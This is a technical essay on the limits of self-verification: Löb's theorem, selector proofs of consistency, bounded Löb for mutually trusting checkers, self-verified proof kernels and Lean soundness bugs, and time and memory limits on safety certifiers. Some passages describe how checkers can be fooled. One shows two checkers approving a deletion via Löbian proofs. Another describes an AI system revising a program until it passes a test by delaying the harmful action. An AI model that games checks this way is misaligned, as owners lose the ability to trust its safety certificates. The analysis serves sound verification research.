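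But small risks add up over many generations. If each handover independently has a 0.1% chance of admitting an unsafe version, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after ten handovers and about 63% after a thousand. The agent also needs some basis for its 99.9% estimate. In the easiest cases, it can calculate exactly what its successor will do, but these cases are unrealistic. For this reason, *Seeking Collaborators* rejects tiling results based on *reflective oracles*, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

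### Recognising an unproved soundness statement

A supplier who claims that later versions are safe may have shown only that each version acts on valid proofs. Anyone judging the claim can check by asking for the last line of the proof. The owner wants a conclusion such as "no later version deletes the original". If the last line is "every command that a later version carries out is provably safe", the supplier still needs a soundness statement to get from "provably safe" to "safe". A conclusion that commands are "proved safe", "approved" or "verified" also needs that further step.

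If the proof reaches the stronger conclusion, the next step is to compare the theory it uses with the one the later versions use. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable, but the supplier should then say how many generations the certificate covers. If both use the same theory T, the argument must rest on something other than the reliability of T's proofs. For example, the later versions may have no access to the disk that holds the originals, or a fixed checker may control what they can do, with the consistency of T stated as a premise. A supplier who claims to have proved in T that whatever T proves about commands is true has either made a mistake or shown that T is inconsistent.

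The assumption can also be hidden in a definition or an axiom. A rule that approves any version that is "safe or provably approved" accepts every version. An axiom that the agent's proofs are reliable makes the theory inconsistent if it also covers proofs that use the axiom itself. If the claim is probabilistic, the owner should ask whether the stated probability covers one handover or all of them, and whether it applies now or only in the long run.

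## What a formal system can prove about itself

People sometimes call a logic or a proof checker "self-verified". Gödel's second theorem rules out one meaning of this, because PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove the sentence "no number is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1". But PA proves several sentences that sound almost the same, and researchers have verified proof checkers in the checkers' own logics. To judge a claim of self-verification, the owner of the backup program needs to know exactly what was proved, in which logic, and on what extra assumption.

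### Finite fragments of Peano arithmetic

PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for every formula. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of them. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms.

The argument is that if all the axioms in the set are true, and each rule leads only from truths to truths, then every line of every proof is true, so 0 = 1, which is false, never appears. PA has no formula that defines truth for all its sentences, but for each number *n* it has a formula Tr*ₙ* that works for sentences of complexity up to *n*. Complexity counts how often a sentence switches between "for every number" and "there is a number". At the lowest level, the formula describes a calculation. At each higher level, a sentence that starts with "there is a number" is true if some number makes the rest of it true,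 and the rest belongs to a lower level. The formula gets longer with each level, so no single formula built this way covers them all.

A proof can use intermediate sentences that are more complex than its axioms. A mechanical method can rewrite the proof without those intermediate sentences, and PA can prove that the method works.

The proofs for the separate fragments do not combine into a proof that PA is consistent, because each one uses a truth formula chosen for its own fragment. PA can even prove that it proves every fragment consistent, but to conclude that every fragment is consistent, it would need a soundness statement that it cannot prove. If PA is consistent, it also follows that no finite set of its axioms implies all the others. Otherwise PA would prove that set consistent, and therefore prove its own consistency.

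The same method shows that for any finite fragment F of PA and any sentence A, PA proves "if F proves A, then A". A version of the backup program that acts on proofs in PA can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in F. The successor can prove less than its predecessor, so this approval only extends the descending chain of theories by a few more steps.

### Consistency as an infinite list of sentences

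Let C(*n*) be the sentence "*n* is not the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, each by a finite check. Gödel's second theorem concerns the single sentence "C(*n*) holds for every *n*". In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Sergei Artemov argued that the infinite list expresses consistency better than the single sentence, and that PA does prove the list.

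Artemov calls such a list a *scheme*. A proof of a scheme in PA has two parts. One is a *selector*, a program that takes *n* and writes out a PA proof of the *n*th sentence. The other is a single PA proof that the selector succeeds for every *n*. Both parts are finite. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) notes that a procedure can decide whether a given pair proves a given scheme, so the pair is a certificate in the usual sense.

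The selector for consistency works like the proof for finite fragments. Given the code of a PA proof, it finds the most complex sentence in that proof, chooses the truth formula for that level of complexity, and writes out a PA proof that every line of the original proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line. The truth formula depends on the proof being examined, so the method gives a separate argument for each *n* rather than one that covers every *n*.

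Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, defends this reading on historical and mathematical grounds. David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, was asking about finite derivations that somebody could write down, each coded by an ordinary number. In some *models* of PA (structures in which all its axioms hold), the sentence "C(*n*) holds for every *n*" also covers extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA cannot rule out that one of these elements behaves like the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no such element corresponds to a proof that anyone could write down. Artemov also points out that mathematicians already accept proofs of schemes, such as the textbook proof of complete induction, which shows how to derive the principle for any given formula.

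One can accept these theorems and still reject the conclusion that PA proves its own consistency, because the disagreement is over what should count as such a proof. One difficulty is that a trivial selector also works. Given *n*, it tests whether *n* is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the test as a proof of C(*n*). If so, it derives C(*n*) from 0 = 1. PA can prove that this selector never fails, using Weaver's argument that each C(*n*) is provably provable. An inconsistent theory can prove the same about itself, so the existence of a selector is no evidence of consistency.

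Artemov accepts that the trivial selector proves nothing of interest. He holds that a consistency proof must begin with a convincing informal argument, and that formalising it in PA only confirms that it uses no principle from outside PA. He adds that the traditional view also depends on an informal judgement, since someone must decide that Gödel's sentence expresses consistency and Rosser's does not. This is a fair point, but once we have settled on Gödel's sentence, a machine can recognise any proof of it. With schemes, a person must also judge whether the selector comes from a genuine argument, which no proof checker can do.

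The extra elements are a weaker reason for preferring the list. They affect every sentence of PA that begins "for every number", including "the backup program does not delete the original at step *n*, for any *n*". The owner means ordinary numbers in both cases. For ordinary numbers, the single sentence is true exactly when every sentence in the list is true, and the two differ only in what PA can prove.

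This difference matters for the program *q*, which searches for a PA proof of its own safety and deletes the original if it finds one. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that *q* is safe. But PA proves the scheme "*q* has not deleted the original by step *n*". The selector runs *q* for *n* steps and records the result. A deletion would mean that PA is inconsistent, and the selector could then derive anything from the contradiction. So if proving a scheme counts as proving safety, PA proves *q* safe. An owner who trusts PA can conclude from the scheme that *q* never deletes the original, but PA cannot prove this.

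Version 1 of the backup program is in the same position as PA. Before it installs version 2, it needs the single sentence that version 2 never deletes the original, which a scheme does not provide. Artemov's claim that his result removes "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI is therefore too strong if it includes this case. The result does cover a system that examines proofs one at a time. For any proof *t*, PA proves "if *t* is a proof of A, then A", because PA can check *t* and either prove A or prove that *t* is not a proof of A.

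Artemov reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA cannot prove, even as a scheme, the consistency of PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. The trivial selector fails for this theory because a contradiction in it would not give one in PA. Artemov also uses a lemma by Elijah Gadsby: if PA can prove that every proof a selector outputs comes from one particular finite fragment of PA, then PA proves the corresponding single sentence. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent PA therefore cannot prove this about any selector for its own consistency, even when it is true. If PA is consistent, it is true of the trivial selector, which then outputs only finite checks that a weak fragment of PA can prove.

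*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) measures how much more can be proved as schemes than as single sentences. It uses *ω-logic*, which allows infinite proofs and lets us infer "every number has the property" from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinals measure the height of such proofs. Ordinary provability in PA corresponds to verifiable proofs of height below ε₀, the length of the ordering in Gentzen's consistency proof. Provability by a selector corresponds to heights up to and including ε₀.

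### Limits on the length of proofs

A real program stops searching at some point, so its designer may care only about proofs up to a certain length. For any given *n*, PA can prove the sentence "no contradiction has a PA proof of at most *n* characters", if it is true, by checking every text up to that length, but the number of texts grows exponentially with *n*. Pavel Pudlák showed in *On the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements in First Order Theories* (1986) that there are much shorter proofs, with a length polynomial in *n*. They again use a truth formula, this time for sentences of at most *n* characters, instead of checking each text. Pudlák also proved, as Harvey Friedman had independently, that the shortest proof has at least *n*^ε characters for some fixed ε above zero, so its length grows without bound as *n* increases.

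With a fixed limit on proof length, PA can even prove soundness statements. For every sentence A, it proves "if A has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then A". Either such a proof exists, in which case PA proves A, or none exists, and PA can confirm that by a search. This may not be enough to let version 1 approve version 2, because the proof of each soundness statement gets longer as the limit rises and may not fit within version 1's own limit. If version 1 relies on the exhaustive search, it also does all of version 2's work in advance. A designer would prefer one general argument that works for every limit, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows why that fails.

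Let □*ₖ*A mean "A has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a formula about a number *k*. The theorem has three conditions:

- The theory can represent every computable function, can write the number *k* in roughly log *k* symbols, and allows abbreviations in proofs.
- A computable function ℰ bounds the cost of describing proofs. If A has a proof of *k* characters, then □*ₖ*A has a proof of at most ℰ(*k*) characters, and the theory can prove the corresponding fact about itself.
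- The limit *f*(*k*) is a computable function that grows faster than ℰ(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*.

> If the theory proves "for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", then there is a number *m* such that the theory proves "for every *k* greater than *m*, *p*(*k*)".

Critch estimates that ℰ grows only in proportion to *k* in proof formats designed for easy checking. Any limit that grows faster than log *k*, such as *f*(*k*) = *k*, then meets the last condition.

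To apply this to the backup program, let *p*(*k*) be "deleting the original is safe" for every *k*. Suppose T proves, for all *k* at once, that if this sentence has a proof of at most *k* characters, then it is true. By the theorem, T proves that deleting the original is safe. But if T describes the disk correctly, it proves that deleting the original is not safe, so a consistent T cannot prove the assurance for all *k* at once.

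The limit does not help because the proofs in Löb's argument are short. Critch uses the sentence "if I have a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", where *g* grows more slowly than *f* but faster than log *k*. Critch first proves this sentence for all sufficiently large *k* at once, in a single proof of fixed length. Turning that into a proof for one particular *k* mainly means writing *k* out, which takes about 20 binary digits when *k* is a million. The proof for a particular *k* therefore grows more slowly than the limit and fits within it once *k* is large enough. The rest of the argument proceeds as in the original theorem.

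Critch mainly applies the bounded theorem to two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other will cooperate. Both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The theory proves that a short proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem it proves that they cooperate. This is surprising because it seems that each program must wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

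This result helps cooperation but undermines some safety checks. Suppose the owner installs two checkers, and each accepts a disk command if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other accepts it. By the same argument, for large enough *k*, both accept the command that deletes the original, without examining what the command does.

### Theories with less arithmetic

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic, and some weaker theories can prove their own consistency. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Dan Willard, 2001) describes theories that do this. They use subtraction and division as basic operations, and they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. Without multiplication, such a theory cannot prove the existence of the very large numbers needed to encode statements about its own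 proofs, so the usual argument for Gödel's theorem can't be carried out inside it.

These theories prove their own consistency in one line, because each has an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Willard showed that adding this axiom does not create a contradiction. Adding a similar axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

If the theory can prove that any two numbers have a sum, the axiom stating its consistency rules out contradictions only for proofs in a restricted format called *semantic tableaux*. For the axiom to cover proofs in the ordinary format, the theory must also give up the ability to prove this fact about addition.

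Despite their limits, Willard's theories can be built to include every theorem of PA that says a checkable event never happens. "The backup program never deletes the original" is a claim of this form. But the theories' statement of their own consistency gives the owner no new reason to trust them. That trust has to rest on Willard's proof that they are consistent, which uses a stronger theory.

### Proof checkers verified in their own logic

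Most of the code in a proof checker helps people write proofs. A small part, the *kernel*, decides which proofs are valid. Verifying the kernel involves two claims. The first is that its code follows the rules of the logic, so that it accepts A only if A has a proof. This is a statement about one program, and Löb's theorem does not prevent the checker's own logic from proving it. The second is that the rules are sound, or at least consistent. No consistent logic of ordinary strength can prove this about itself, so a proof requires either verifying a weaker logic or adding an assumption.

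In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison examined HOL Light, a proof checker for higher-order logic, in which statements can refer to sets and functions as well as numbers. He modelled its kernel, about 400 lines of code, within HOL Light and proved in two ways that it never derives a contradiction. The first proof removes the axiom that an infinite set exists from the logic being examined. The second keeps that axiom but strengthens the logic used for the proof with an extra axiom, which supplies a larger universe of sets. The model omits the rules for introducing new definitions.

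Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues went further in *Candle* (2022). Candle is a new version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They used HOL4, a different checker for nearly the same logic, to prove that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. The proof assumes a large enough universe of sets.

Jared Davis's dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), describes Milawa, a system that avoids the question of soundness. Milawa begins with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in tiny steps, then moves to more capable checkers that accept larger steps. For each new checker, Milawa checks a proof that anything the new checker accepts also has a proof in tiny steps. This shows that the accepted statements are provable by the old rules, not that they are true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.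 But a user who switches to the new checker because of this proof relies on the logic never proving a false claim about what is provable, as with Weaver's rule for acting on "it is provable". The owner of the backup program could use this method to replace a slow checker with a faster one, but not with one that uses stronger axioms.

MetaCoq, a project led by Matthieu Sozeau, verifies a checker for Coq in Coq. (Coq is now called Rocq, and the project MetaRocq.) In Coq, a proof is a kind of program, and checking the proof means checking the program's type. MetaCoq's proof assumes that all computations in Coq's logic terminate. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, since a proof of a contradiction would reduce to a simplest form, and no contradiction has a proof in simplest form. Coq therefore cannot prove the assumption if Coq is consistent. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro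 2024), MetaCoq also assumes the correctness of the guard checker, the part of Coq that rejects recursive definitions that might run forever. That part has had soundness bugs.

### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's own project, Lean4Lean, is a checker for Lean written in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof checker similar to Coq, and its official kernel is written in C++. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel. Running it on Mathlib shows whether it gives the same result as the official kernel. Proving that Lean4Lean follows Lean's rules is a separate task, which is incomplete.

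The published version of the paper reports proofs for some representative functions of the checker. Other results depend on conjectures, such as *unique typing*, which states that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's rules. Carneiro published a proof of unique typing in 2019 but later found an error in it. The largest gap concerns *inductive types*, which Lean uses to define things like numbers, lists and trees. The checker handles them in practice, but the formal account does not yet specify what a valid definition of one adds to the logic.

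MetaCoq's assumption about termination is false for Lean. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a Lean expression whose computation never ends. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Such a limit can make a checker reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one.

Carneiro's earlier work also showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with axioms for any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The argument does not depend on unique typing, but it covers Lean 3 and does not address some features of Lean 4. According to the talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, January 2026), nobody has yet formalised a proof that Lean is sound.

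| Project | What the proof shows | Checked in | Extra assumption | Still in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | A model of the kernel never derives a contradiction | HOL Light | A larger universe of sets, or no infinite set in the logic under examination | HOL Light's kernel, and the match between model and code |
| Candle | Every theorem the machine code outputs is valid | HOL4 | A large enough universe of sets | HOL4's kernel, the hardware and the model of it |
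| Milawa | New checkers accept only what the old rules can prove | Milawa | None for this claim | The first checker and the system that runs it |
| MetaCoq | The checker accepts exactly what Coq's rules allow | Coq | All computations terminate; the guard checker is correct | Coq's kernel, and the tools that compile and run the checker |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's rules | Lean | Unique typing and other conjectures | Lean's kernel and compiler, and the unverified parts |

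Every row except Candle's is partly circular. If HOL Light's kernel accepts false statements, it might also accept a false statement about itself. The proof is still useful evidence against accidental errors, because a bug would have to affect this particular proof in just the right way to go unnoticed. It gives much less protection if whoever wrote the proof was trying to exploit a bug.

Trying to write such a proof can also expose bugs, even if no one finishes it. Carneiro reports that work on Lean4Lean led to finding and fixing one soundness bug in Lean's kernel. MetaRocq's developers found a bug in Rocq while studying when it is safe to remove unused variables from a proof's context.

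### Soundness bugs in Lean in July 2026

Two more bugs in Lean's kernel came to light within a week in 2026. Each let a malicious metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and constructs proofs, make the kernel accept any statement, including a contradiction. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. This bug posed little new danger, because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already interfere in simpler ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

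Ramana Kumar discovered the second bug, which did affect comparator. Version 4.32.2 fixed it on 28 July. It involved inductive types defined in terms of other inductive types. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, but some parameters disappeared at this step and the kernel never checked them. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the error, but a metaprogram could send the definition straight to the kernel. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes the bug as a mistake in the code, not in Lean's underlying theory. The bug was in the area where Lean4Lean's formal account is least complete.

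Carneiro recommends independent reimplementation as a defence against such mistakes, alongside testing and formal verification. Lean4Lean offers only some of this protection because, according to Lean's site for comparing checkers, it derives directly from the C++ code and so probably shares some of its bugs. Nanoda, a checker written separately in Rust, did not have Kumar's bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A repository about the Collatz conjecture that relied on the kernel bug also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

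Two independently written checkers are unlikely to make the same accidental mistake about a proof, so their agreement is evidence that the proof is valid. That evidence is weaker when the proof comes from someone who has studied both checkers and looked for a flaw in each. If the backup program supplies its own safety proof, the owner should treat the program as if it had done this. The checker's record of catching honest mistakes is little evidence of how it will handle a proof designed to deceive it.

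## What a time or memory limit changes

The halting problem and Rice's theorem assume that programs have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer offers. For any finite machine, some procedure correctly determines whether it will ever delete a file. But the obvious procedure can take longer than anyone could wait, and every procedure that is always right is slow on some programs. Löb's theorem doesn't depend on unlimited time or memory, because it concerns what a theory can prove, whatever computer we use.

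### Running a machine until it repeats itself

A machine's *configuration* is everything that determines its next step, including the contents of its memory and its position in the program. If all of this fits in *m* bits, the machine has at most 2ᵐ configurations. Suppose the backup program makes no random choices and receives no new data while it runs. Within 2ᵐ steps, it either stops or runs out of new configurations and returns to an earlier one, after which it repeats the same steps forever. So if the program has not deleted the original after 2ᵐ steps, it never will.

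For very small machines, exact answers are easy to get. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines with three states in a simple model and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden operation and 894 do. The number of configurations soon becomes too large for this approach:

| Bits of state | Configurations | Time to run through them at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds |
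| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Three hundred bits hold fewer than forty characters of text, so even a tiny program can exceed the last row.

These are worst-case times for a certifier that only runs the program. A backup program might add one to a 64-bit counter at every step and delete the original when the counter reaches its maximum. Running it to the end would take centuries, but anyone who reads the code can see what it will do. This raises the possibility that a certifier that reads code could find a shortcut for every program.

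### A time limit

Limits on how long a program can run are common. Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, charges for computation and stops any program that exhausts its budget. Suppose the owner wants to know only whether the backup program deletes the original within its first *t* steps on a given input. A certifier can always find out by running the program for *t* steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct certifier can be much faster than this on every program.

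The proof uses a time-limited version of *q*, the program that deletes the original if it finds a certificate of its own safety. The new program, *qₜ*, has the number *t* written into it:

```
run the certifier on this program with time limit t
if it answers "no deletion within t steps":
    delete the original file
otherwise:
    stop
```

If the certifier answers early enough, *qₜ* has time to do the opposite of what the answer predicts before step *t*. It deletes if the answer is "no deletion" and does not delete if the answer is "deletion", so the certifier is wrong either way. A certifier that is always right must therefore run for so long that *qₜ* cannot finish running it and act before the limit.

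Running a certifier inside another program may be slower than running it directly, but on an ordinary computer the slowdown is at most a constant factor. The certifier therefore needs at least *t*/*c* steps on *qₜ* once *t* is large, where *c* depends on the certifier but not on *t*. The text of *qₜ* grows only with the number of digits in *t*. A year at a billion steps a second is about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, so setting the limit to a year adds at most 17 digits to the program but makes the certifier run for at least 1/*c* of a year.

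The same argument works for the confidentiality and responsiveness requirements, using a program that publishes the secret, or one that leaves a request unanswered, if the certifier outputs "compliant" for it within the limit.

A certifier that runs *qₜ* for all *t* steps correctly reports that *qₜ* deletes nothing within the limit, because the program spends those steps running its own copy of the certifier. But when the owner runs *qₜ*, that copy reaches the same answer just after step *t*, and *qₜ* then deletes the original file, even though the certificate was true. A time-limited certificate protects the file only if something stops the program at the limit.

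Pérez-Acle concludes that checking a program in advance cannot always be faster than running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. For a single input, both take about *t* steps in the worst case. If the certifier must cover every input of *L* bits by running the program, it needs up to 2ᴸ runs, while the sandbox adds overhead only to the runs the owner wants anyway.

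The theorem concerns certifiers that work from the program alone. Someone might instead supply a certificate that is hard to find but quick to check. Pérez-Acle notes that if every program, safe or unsafe, had a short certificate of this kind for its time-limited verdict, then every problem solvable in exponential time would have solutions that are quick to check. Nobody has proved this false, but most complexity theorists doubt it.

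### Certifiers that may abstain

Pérez-Acle's time theorem requires an answer for every program. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for an accurate system A, which may reply "don't know" but never answers wrongly. Their program runs A on the program's own text to find out whether the program halts within *t* steps. The program halts if A answers no and loops forever otherwise.

If A is accurate, this program does not halt within *t* steps, because it can halt only after A answers that it won't halt in time, and A gives that answer only if it is true. Apart from running A, the program takes a fixed number of steps, *c*. If A answered within *t* − *c* steps that the program won't halt in time, the program would halt within the limit and make the answer false. If A answered that the program halts, the program would loop forever, so that answer would be false too. A can therefore only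 abstain within *t* − *c* steps.

People who assume that A is accurate can prove the right answer in a few lines, and the proof grows with *t* only by the digits needed to write *t*. A can never give the right answer in the version without a time limit, but here it can if it runs for long enough. The advantage that Panigrahy and Sharan find for people is therefore speed, and it still depends on the premise that A is accurate, which A lacks.

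Panigrahy and Sharan also express the result in terms of *graphs*, which are points joined by arrows. As in their planning problems, the points are a program's configurations and the arrows are its steps, so the program halts within the limit if a short enough path leads from the start to a halting configuration. Someone checking the backup program could search in the same way for a path to a state in which the original is gone. They prove that for every accurate system and every *t*, there is a graph of size *t* that has no such path, and the system needs nearly *t* steps to establish this. An exhaustive search of such a graph takes time roughly proportional to *t*, so the system can be only slightly faster than that.

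This result depends on how the system receives the graph. Its input is a short program that computes the arrows leaving any given point, so the description can be tiny compared with the graph. If the system received a full list of points and arrows, it would need about *t* steps just to read it.

### A memory limit

Pérez-Acle uses the same idea to show how much memory a certifier needs. Suppose a certifier is always right about whether a program that uses at most *m* bits of memory ever deletes the original. A program could run the certifier on its own text, delete the original if the answer is "safe", and otherwise do nothing. This program needs the certifier's memory plus an overhead that depends on the length of the certifier's code. If the total were at most *m* bits, the certifier would have to be right about this program, but either answer would be wrong. So the certifier needs more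 than *m* minus the overhead, in bits.

The backup program therefore cannot contain a certifier that correctly judges every program with as much memory as the backup program. It can still contain one that sometimes abstains, or one that judges only much smaller programs.

The certifier can give the right answer with roughly twice the memory of the program it judges, plus a little for the simulator. It simulates the program in *m* bits and uses about *m* more to count the steps up to 2ᵐ, which may take an extremely long time.

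Pérez-Acle also applies the time theorem with *t* = 2ᵐ to argue that judging programs with *m* bits of memory takes a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ in the worst case. The program constructed in the proof has short code, but the proof does not show that it runs in *m* bits of memory, because it has to run the certifier, which may need more. The argument therefore does not rule out a certifier that judges all *m*-bit programs quickly.

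A certifier that runs in time polynomial in *m* and the program's length exists if and only if P = PSPACE, meaning that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Programs written to defeat a certifier

Pérez-Acle tested the time theorem on eight certifiers. A generator took each certifier's code and produced the *qₜ* for it, with limits of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 steps. Only the certifier that ran the program for the whole limit was right. It answered correctly at all eight limits, taking *t* + 1 steps each time. It also correctly judged all 40 examples in a benchmark of harmless programs.

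The other seven certifiers were wrong at every limit. Two ran the program for only part of the limit, one for *t*/2 steps and the other for √*t*. One searched the code for the text of the forbidden operation, one judged programs by their length, and one flipped a coin. Of the last two, one always answered "safe" and the other always answered "unsafe". Each *qₜ* was only a few hundred characters long, whatever the limit.

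Only some of these errors would harm the owner. The certifier that always answers "unsafe" wrongly rejects a program that then does nothing. The one that stops halfway answers "safe" after *t*/2 + 1 steps, and *qₜ* performs the forbidden operation two steps later. The coin-flipper is wrong every time only if *qₜ* gets the same coin flips as the owner, as it can when a computer generates them from a fixed starting number. With fresh flips each time, the coin-flipper would be right about half the time.

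### Random programs

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, to find out how often a short test fails on programs not designed to defeat it. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if the forbidden operation had not occurred.

| Length of test, in steps | Unsafe programs of 24 instructions that pass |
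|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At each length, half the unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation within two to six steps. The latest first violation came at step 123.

Longer programs need longer tests. The eight-step test caught every unsafe four-instruction program, but the share it missed rose steadily with program length. Few of the accepted programs were unsafe, though, because few programs were unsafe in the first place. About 0.5% of all 24-instruction programs were unsafe and passed the test.

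Tests for confidentiality have a different problem, which is that they reject some compliant programs however long the test is. The test compares the logs that a program has published by a given step for the two values of the secret, and rejects the program if they differ. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly reject between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share does not fall as the test gets longer. At 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. All of them publish the same endless, repeating log for both values, but at different speeds, so one log has more entries whenever the test stops. A test that ignored the extra entries would accept these programs, but it would also accept a program that leaks the secret by ending its log early for one value.

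### What a random sample leaves out

In this sample, few programs delay a violation for long, because a long delay takes several instructions working together. The program *qₜ* is even more specialised, since it contains a certifier and acts against the certifier's answer. Random instructions hardly ever produce such a program, but an attacker can write one on purpose. The owner therefore cannot use the failure rate on random programs to estimate the risk from a supplier who knows the test.

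The results also depend on details of the programming language. A program can delay an action by first counting down from some number *n*. In Pérez-Acle's language, such a program acts at step 2*n* + 3. The random programs could use only the numbers 0 to 7 directly, so a single countdown from one of these numbers delays the action until step 17 at most. If the language allowed *n* to be a million, a program of the same length could wait two million steps. For any fixed test length, some countdown program passes the test and violates the requirement later.

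Pérez-Acle also labeled a program only if its runs ended, repeated a configuration or met some other condition that settled its status, and left the rest out of the error counts. This avoids counting a program as safe merely because it ran for a long time without incident. But it can remove the programs that are hardest to judge, which makes short tests look better than they are.

Software that people write also differs from random instructions because it contains dates, counters and rarely used options. A harmful action may therefore come late even if nobody intended the delay. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after about 49.7 days. If a backup program then misjudges the age of every file and deletes those it considers old, a month of testing will not reveal the fault.

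How a program is selected also matters. Suppose an AI system writes a backup program, runs the owner's test, and revises the program until it passes. The owner then sees only programs that pass, but some revisions may have postponed a deletion past the end of the test instead of removing it.

### AI systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always produce acceptable outputs. They propose to avoid this problem by building systems from components proved to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

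Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs a fixed number of calculations, so the network always finishes. If its inputs are *L* bits long, there are 2ᴸ of them. Given a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for an input, someone could in principle run the network on every input and check each result. Whether all its outputs are acceptable is therefore decidable, but Melo and colleagues accept that this method is impractical. A network that reads only 300 bits has 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. They mention that one could instead go through the regions of inputs on which the network behaves linearly, though large networks can have an enormous number of these too.

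Melo and colleagues also propose running the judge function on each output as the system produces it. If the judge function rejects an output, the system returns a fixed acceptable output instead. For the backup program, this could mean replacing a harmful disk command with one that does nothing. The guarantee is only as good as the judge function, and they regard defining that function as the main practical difficulty.

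A safety claim can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. The backup programs that simulate a machine for *n* steps on night *n* finish every run, yet no procedure can decide for all of them whether some run will delete the file. In the neural network example, decidability depends as much on the limit on input size as on the guarantee of halting. A program that never halts can also be safe, for instance if it copies files in an endless loop and cannot delete them.

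*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, discusses what happens when a halting model runs in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece and may never produce the marker that ends it, so developers set a maximum length. If another program uses the model as an *agent*, calling it repeatedly and carrying out actions between calls, the whole system may again run forever. Checking single outputs with a judge function also does not show what a long series of outputs does. The preprint suggests a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

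This remedy would suit a program that handles one task and stops, but the owner of the files wants backups every night. Restarting the program each night creates a loop if one night's run leaves data on the disk that affects the next. A certificate for a single run applies to every night only if it covers every state that earlier runs could have left on the disk.

In their preprint, Melo and colleagues respond to the objection that real computers are finite. They argue that checking a computer would require a much larger one, which would require a still larger one to check it, and so on. The step-counting certifier shows that roughly twice the memory is enough at each stage, so the obstacle is time. A memory of a million bits allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ configurations, so instead of relying on finite memory, they propose limiting a system to a manageable number of steps, such as 2⁸⁰. But 2⁸⁰ steps would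 take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, so the limit would have to be far lower before anyone could check the system by running it to the end.

Halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, given a limit on the inputs and enough time. Melo and colleagues state that halting does not itself make the system aligned.

### Does a theorem about all finite machines apply to one?

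One objection is that the halting proposal only moves the undecidability elsewhere. This objection relies on *Trakhtenbrot's theorem*, which Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of files and the relation "is a copy of". Sentences of *first-order logic* describe such structures using "for every object" and "there is an object", as in "every file has a copy". Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure decides, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

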